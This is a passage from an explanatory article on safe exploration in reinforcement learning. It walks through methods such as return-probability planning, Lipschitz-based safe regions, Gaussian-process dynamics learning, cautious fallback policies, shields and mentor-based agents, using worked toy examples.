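Without the repair crew, the agent should wait for a lead of four instead of three. The difference between the right lever and the wrong one has risen from 110 points to 1,100, but one extra step is enough because each step divides the odds of a wreck by 5.7. Waiting for a lead of five would save less than a point on average and take about one and a half more tests.

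A harmless test also makes possible the kind of guarantee that Heaven or Hell rules out. Over 100 rounds, an agent that knew the levers would earn 1,000 points, so waiting for a lead of four has a regret of 6.8. Over 10,000 rounds, the best lead is seven and the regret is only 10.5. These figures are the same whichever lever leads to the prize, so they hold for any prior, provided the agent knows how reliable the lamp is and that testing never causes a wreck.

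### When looking is the dangerous act

Hidden state can ruin an agent even when it knows all the rules. Suppose meeting the tiger behind the wooden doors also ends the run, again with 100 rounds ahead. The best plan is to open a door at a lead of four while at least 49 rounds remain, and at a lead of three after that. This plan is worth about 420 points, but the agent has a 27% chance of meeting the tiger during the run. The risk of ruin at the levers was only 0.1% because the agent took it once, whereas here the tiger moves and the agent takes a new risk every round.

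Not knowing the rules is therefore not always more dangerous than not knowing the state. But the agent at the doors knows the rules, so it can work out the risk of every plan before it acts, and a designer who finds 27% too high can choose a safer plan. Waiting for a lead of six in every round reduces the total risk to 0.3% and the average score to about 142 points. The agent also knows that listening is harmless. If one listen in a thousand woke the tiger, the agent would know that too and could account for it in its plan. An agent that knows the rules can work out whether there is a safe way to observe the state, though knowing the rules doesn't guarantee that there is one.

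An agent that doesn't know the rules may lack this information. In a maze like Loxley's, the explorer always sees which square it is in, but it may learn that a square is a trap only by entering it.

The lever example shows how much depends on knowing one harmless action. Suppose the two levers and the test are replaced by three identical buttons, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Its first press is equally likely to find the prize, light the lamp or cause a wreck. If the lamp lights, the agent has found the test and can carry on as before. The best plan is worth about 631 points instead of 993, and the risk of ruin rises from 0.1% to 33%, even though the agent sees as well as before and the lamp is just as reliable. Labelling the test button would remove nearly all of the risk without telling the agent which of the other two buttons leads to the prize.

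## Ways to explore safely and what each must know beforehand

In safe exploration, the designer can't supply the transition function, so they supply something else that lets the agent reject dangerous actions without trying them, such as a belief about which moves it can undo, a region known to be safe, a cautious policy, a partial model, or a person to ask. Each method's safety guarantee holds only if what the designer supplied is correct.

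### A way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) lets an agent explore wherever it can probably return from. The agent starts with a prior over transition functions. Before following a plan, it calculates the chance that it could get back to its starting point afterwards, and rejects the plan if that chance is below a limit the designer chose. Among the remaining plans, it prefers those that visit unfamiliar states.

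The calculation has to treat uncertainty about the dynamics differently from randomness in them. Suppose the agent can enter a storeroom whose door either always opens from the inside or never does, and it assigns a probability of ½ to each. An agent that plans with the average of the two transition functions treats each attempt to leave as a separate coin toss, so it calculates a 99.9% chance of getting out within ten attempts, when the true chance is 50%.

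Moldovan and Abbeel correct this by subtracting a penalty for each step, equal to the average distance between the possible transition probabilities and their mean. In the storeroom the penalty is ½ per attempt, which reduces the guaranteed chance of return to zero however many attempts the agent plans. The true chance is higher, so the agent may reject plans that are safe enough. Moldovan and Abbeel accept this because finding the best plan among all the safe ones is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

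In one of their simulations, each square of a landscape has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. An agent at height 4 that drops to height 2 can't get back without finding a square of height 3. If it could reach only three unseen squares from there, the chance that at least one had height 3 would be 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%. An agent that simply prefers new squares would still make the drop, but a required minimum of 90% would forbid it.

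The guarantee holds only on average over the prior, so it is worthless if the prior is too optimistic about doors or cliffs. It also covers only what the state description includes. If the description leaves out a window, a robot that breaks the window and drives home counts as having returned to its starting state.

### A safe region and smooth dynamics

An agent does not need a prior over every possible transition function if it has a small region where it is safe, and if similar actions in similar places have similar results. It can then explore outwards from that region.

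Early methods of this kind dealt with a different gap in the agent's knowledge. In 2015, Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, which searches for the best settings of a system without trying any that are likely to be unsafe. A year later, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause adapted the idea in SafeMDP for an agent that has to travel between states. The agent knows where its moves lead but not which states are dangerous. It measures the danger of its current state and assumes that danger varies smoothly between states, which lets it estimate how dangerous nearby states could be. It enters a new state only if it can get there and back through safe ones. A later algorithm, GoOSE, concentrates on the states that matter for reaching a goal. In both SafeMDP and GoOSE, the environment is known in the textbook sense because the agent has the transition function.

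The same reasoning works when the dynamics are unknown. Suppose a robot drives along a pier that ends at 10 metres. It can brake only at whole-metre marks, and it doesn't know how far it will slide at each one. Once it has stopped, it can always reverse. At mark 3 it slid 0.5 metres, and the designer guarantees that the slide changes by at most 0.2 metres from one mark to the next.

At mark 8, the slide can't exceed 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.5 metres, so the robot would stop by 9.5. At mark 9, it might slide 1.7 metres and go over the edge. So the robot brakes at 8 and slides 0.6 metres. This measurement lowers the limit for mark 9 to 0.8 metres, which shows that braking there is safe too.

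Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, turn this into a general procedure for deterministic environments. Their *uncertain model* lists every next state that might follow from each action. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs in which every state meets the safety requirement, and every next state on the list has a further action in the zone. The agent can therefore stay in the zone forever, whichever listed outcome occurs. The procedure repeats two steps:

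1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It collects data throughout that zone and deletes every next state that the data or the smoothness limit rules out.

Deleting possibilities can only make the zone larger, and a larger zone lets the agent collect more data. With finitely many states and actions, the process must eventually stop at what Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium, where neither the zone nor the model can improve further. They also prove that the agent needs some form of continuity. Without it, the agent could learn nothing about actions outside the zone from data collected inside it, so the zone could never grow.

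The test used a simulated object with a position from −20 to 20 and a velocity from −15 to 15. The agent can change the velocity by up to 2 per step and must keep both position and velocity within these ranges. The smoothness limit is a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest possible ratio of a difference in outcomes to the difference in states and actions that produced it. Its true value here is 1.73.

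| Lipschitz constant the agent assumes | Rounds until the zone stops growing | Share of the largest truly safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

The pier example shows why a little extra caution can have such a large effect. If the designer allows the slide to change by 0.5 metres per mark, the robot can still work its way to mark 8. But after sliding 0.6 metres there, it has to allow for 1.1 metres at mark 9, which would take it to 10.1. It never tries mark 9, so it never learns that the slide there is only 0.6 metres.

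Setting the Lipschitz constant too low is worse. If ice makes the robot slide 2 metres at mark 9, it goes over the edge on its first visit. It couldn't have predicted this from its earlier measurements, which all came from places without ice. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high constant, lowering it until the agent can do something useful, and using data to estimate the true value. But data from the safe zone can only prove that a constant is too low, not that it is high enough for places the agent hasn't visited.

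Yang and colleagues point out that an agent with an inaccurate model stays safe as long as the model's worst prediction is at least as bad as what really happens. In their experiments, the agent never violated a constraint, but it didn't always find the whole safe zone. With a simulated pendulum, it found 52% of the zone under the default settings.

### Learning the dynamics in a single run

Yang and colleagues let the agent choose any starting state, which a robot on a real pier can't do. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its agent has one run without resets and begins in a known safe region where it can keep control under every plausible model. It estimates the dynamics with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and a margin of error for places without data.

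Every plan the agent carries out must obey the safety limits and end in the safe region under all the models that still fit the data. Under at least one of those models, the plan must also pass through a state where the dynamics are still uncertain. The agent might not reach that state, because that model could be wrong. But if it misses by more than noise can explain, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the agent learns from that error instead.

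Their algorithm, SageDynX, applies this to an agent that must also collect reward. It compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with the reward it can guarantee, and stops exploring once the two are close. It always keeps a plan for returning to the safe region but usually replans before having to use it. Likewise, the robot on the pier would need to know that it could reverse, but it wouldn't have to drive back to the start after every measurement.

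The designer can choose the probability with which the agent both stays within its limits at every step and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The policy is nearly optimal only for rewards over a fixed number of steps, and only compared with policies that the agent can reach through a series of small, safe changes. For example, if a motorcycle could clear a gap at full speed but would fall in at any lower speed above zero, the agent would never discover that it could make the jump.

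In simulations of a racing car and of a drone in disturbed air, Prajapat and colleagues compared SageDynX with an agent that explored first and then pursued its task. For the drone, the exploration phase lasted 500 steps. Over ten runs of each task, SageDynX had about a tenth of the other agent's regret, because it learned only the parts of the dynamics it needed. SageDynX relies on a known bound on the noise and on dynamics as smooth as the designer assumed. A gust stronger than the bound could push the drone out of its limits even if its model were otherwise perfect.

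### When the agent may slip

If outcomes involve chance, the agent also has to consider where it might land by accident. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, study this with an agent like SafeMDP's, which has the transition probabilities but doesn't know which states are dangerous. Their method adds a state to the safe set only if it passes three tests:

- the state is safe to be in, with high confidence;
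- from there, the agent can get back to the existing safe set without any possible slip taking it into danger;
- the agent can reach the state by moves whose every possible outcome also passes the first two tests.

In one experiment, a simulated robot navigated eight maps with hazards such as craters. Each move had a 35% chance of reaching its target square, and otherwise took the robot to one of the two squares diagonally beside the target. The robot reached its goal in all 80 trials without entering a dangerous square. A version of GoOSE that checked only the target square, and not the squares the robot might slip into, reached the goal in 35% of trials and entered a dangerous square in the other 65%.

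The results were worse when Shinde and colleagues let positions vary continuously and dropped the test for a safe return. The robot broke the safety limit in 6.8% of 425 runs, compared with 49.8% for the other method. They attribute the violations and failures mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process, which determine how far the robot generalises from one measurement. So an agent that knows the odds of every slip can still be unsafe if it misjudges how quickly danger varies from place to place.

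### A cautious policy

A designer who can't describe a safe region may still have a policy that behaves safely, perhaps from a simulator or from records of past driving. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy as a fallback. Its algorithm, SOOPER, trains a second policy to earn more reward and lets it act only while the fallback could still take over in time.

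Unsafe events have costs, and the agent has a budget d for each episode. At each step t, the ambitious policy proposes an action a_t in state s_t, and the agent checks whether

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Here c with the subscript <t is the discounted cost so far. Q is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy chooses the action instead. The agent repeats the check at the next step, so the ambitious policy can choose actions again if the estimate falls.

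Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 6, and we ignore discounting. The model predicts a further cost of 2 and adds 3 because it has little data about this situation. The total of 11 exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. If later data reduce the added amount from 3 to 1, the total in the same situation is 9 and the ambitious policy may continue. As the model improves, the cautious policy takes over less often.

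The ambitious policy learns in simulated runs of the agent's own model. Each run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there. The ambitious policy therefore learns to avoid a handover whenever it can safely do better. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which helps it discover actions the agent had wrongly considered too risky. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the budget and total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

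They tried this on a real remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing its controls 60 times a second. The cautious policy came from a simulator. After training, the car earned about twice as much reward as that policy did. It stayed within its safety budget throughout all five repetitions of the experiment.

Keeping the expected cost within a budget is a weaker guarantee than avoiding every accident. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, the agent could crash once in every hundred episodes on average. The method also assumes that the agent starts over after each episode. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run and giving guarantees about particular states as open problems.

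If the cautious policy isn't as safe as the designer thinks, the agent has nothing to fall back on. The policy and the cost estimate can also fail for the same reason. Suppose the real car's brakes are weaker than in any model the designer considered plausible. The cautious policy then brakes too late, and the cost estimate is too low to trigger the handover early enough.

### A partial model of the dangers

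*Shielding* requires less knowledge of good behaviour and more knowledge of danger. The designer supplies a simplified model of which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are or what rewards they bring. A program called a shield uses this model to find and block actions after which the agent might be unable to prevent an accident. The agent learns from experience which of the remaining actions are best. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) introduced this approach to reinforcement learning.

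Suppose an agent controls the valve of a water tank that must hold between 10 and 100 litres. Every three seconds, it chooses whether to open or close the valve. In that time, the level rises by 0 to 6 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 3 litres if it is closed. The shield blocks opening the valve above 94 litres and closing it below 13. Between those levels, the agent may choose either action, and it can learn when filling the tank uses the least energy.

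The shield doesn't require data on how much water people use on a typical morning, so it is useful when the environment is only partly unknown, as when an engineer knows the capacity of a pipe but not the habits of the customers. The agent also doesn't need to be reset after each attempt. However, Prajapat and colleagues note that adding a shield to a learning algorithm usually invalidates the algorithm's guarantees about regret and optimality.

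If the model leaves out a possible outcome, the shield may allow an action it was meant to block. For example, if a burst valve let in 10 litres in three seconds, opening it at 94 litres would make the tank overflow.

### A shield when the state is hidden

The agent at the tank knows the tank's level exactly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) extends shields to agents that can't see the state. The shield keeps a list of every state the agent might be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. This requires knowledge of which transitions and observations are possible, but not of how probable each state is.

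Suppose the gauge on the tank can be wrong by up to 5 litres. At a reading of 92, the true level may be from 87 to 97. Opening the valve would be safe at 87 but not at 97, so the shield blocks it. The agent has to stop filling the tank at a reading of 89 instead of 94, even though nothing about the valve has changed.

The rules help the agent recover some of the lost room. If the gauge reads 50, the true level is between 45 and 55. After the agent opens the valve, the level must be between 45 and 61. If the gauge then reads 62, the gauge alone puts the level between 57 and 67. Combining the two ranges puts it between 57 and 61, a range of four litres instead of ten.

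If the gauge is inaccurate enough, no action is safe. With an error of up to 45 litres, a first reading of 53 could come from a nearly full tank or a nearly empty one. Opening the valve might make the tank overflow, and closing it might let the level fall below 10. An agent that could see the level would always have a safe action.

Such a shield can also be far too strict. At the wooden doors, no number of growls rules out either position of the tiger, so the shield would block both doors forever. The agent would listen at every step, for a total of −20 points with γ = 0.95, compared with 19.4 for opening a door once one side has two more growls than the other. If growls were never wrong, a single growl would rule out one position, and the shield would let the agent open the door there.

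For the same reason, the shield would block both levers in the two-lever problem if the designer treated their wiring as a hidden part of the state. The shield allows only actions that are certain to be safe, and the evidence can only change how likely each lever is to be safe. A designer who accepts a small risk can instead limit the probability of an accident, but the shield then needs reliable probabilities as well as a list of possible outcomes.

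Carr and colleagues tested their shields in simulated tasks where the agent rarely receives a reward. The shields kept the agents safe and could help them learn faster and perform better in the end, since an agent that avoids early disasters spends more time on useful attempts. Agents that had trained with a shield could remain safe after the researchers switched it off. The experiments don't guarantee this, and an agent without its shield has only its training to rely on in an unfamiliar situation.

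### Someone to ask

If the designer can't say in advance what is safe, the agent may be able to ask someone during the run. In Heaven or Hell, the agent needs only one answer from a person who knows where each action leads.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed an agent called Mentee as an alternative to agents that must eventually try everything. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. The rest of the time, it takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. In a simple simulation with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the agents that had to try everything. But the guarantee again starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so it doesn't rule out a fatal mistake before the agent has learned enough.

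Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives a stronger guarantee by assuming more about the adviser. The adviser must never walk into a trap, and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The agent uses a version of Thompson sampling, but lets the adviser act when it isn't confident that its own next action is safe. Its regret grows more slowly than the length of the run, even though the environment has traps and never restarts. The proof covers finite numbers of states, actions and candidate models.

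The adviser doesn't have to be skilled. If it takes the best action only 1% of the time and is otherwise harmless, the agent will see the best action after about 100 handovers on average. The adviser must also never enter a trap, which is a much more demanding condition. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a fatal mistake in each handover, it has a 63% chance of making at least one over a thousand handovers.

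An agent with finitely many states can learn about each one separately, but a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so it has to apply what it learned in earlier situations to new ones. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: if the mentor's action was right in one state, taking it in another state is worse than what the mentor would do there by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states.

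A simplified agent shows what this achieves and why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose n numbers between 0 and 1 describe each state. The agent divides the space of states into cubes with sides of length r, asks the mentor once in each cube it enters, and repeats the answer whenever it returns to that cube. If distance means the largest difference in any one number, then over T steps

$$\text{questions}\le\frac{1}{r^{n}},\qquad \text{regret}\le L\,r\,T$$

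Small cubes make the agent more accurate but mean more questions. Choosing r = 1/T^{1/(n+1)} limits both quantities to the order of T^{n/(n+1)}, which grows more slowly than T. For a million steps, ignoring rounding and constants, this gives:

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Questions in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 139,000 |
| 20 | 518,000 |

When the state consists of twenty numbers, the agent asks at about half of all steps, because the number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If r is 0.1, there are 100 cubes in two dimensions and a million in six. Methods that extend a safe region face a similar problem when the dynamics are rough. Under one common measure of roughness, with the parameter ν = 3/2 and a state of six numbers, the lower bound of Prajapat and colleagues implies that halving the permitted error multiplies the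 required number of measurements by 64.

The simplified agent's total regret still grows, which isn't good enough if regret measures the risk of a catastrophe. With L = 1, keeping its total risk below 1 over a million steps would require cubes smaller than a millionth. Even in one dimension, cubes that small would allow the agent to ask a new question at every step. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, without a further assumption, any algorithm either asks at a constant rate throughout the run or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

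They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn by standard methods. For example, if the agent knows that the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, it can infer from seeing the mentor brake at 20 metres that it should also brake at 10 metres. With this assumption, total regret and the fraction of steps at which the agent asks both go to zero as the planned run gets longer.

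In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to earning reward in any MDP, including ones with traps and no resets. Under similar assumptions, regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so the agent gradually stops needing its mentor. None of the agents in Heaven or Hell could have reached that point alone.

Local generalization is an assumption about the environment that can be false. For example, an agent might eat a poisonous mushroom because its mentor had approved a safe one that looked almost the same. A finer measure of distance could solve this if the agent can perceive the difference between the two mushrooms. If it can't, the missing information is part of a hidden state, and the mentor's earlier answers may no longer apply.

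How often the agent has to ask also depends on how long an answer stays true. Over a hundred rounds, an agent has to ask which lever to pull only once, but it has to ask which door to open every round because the answer may change.
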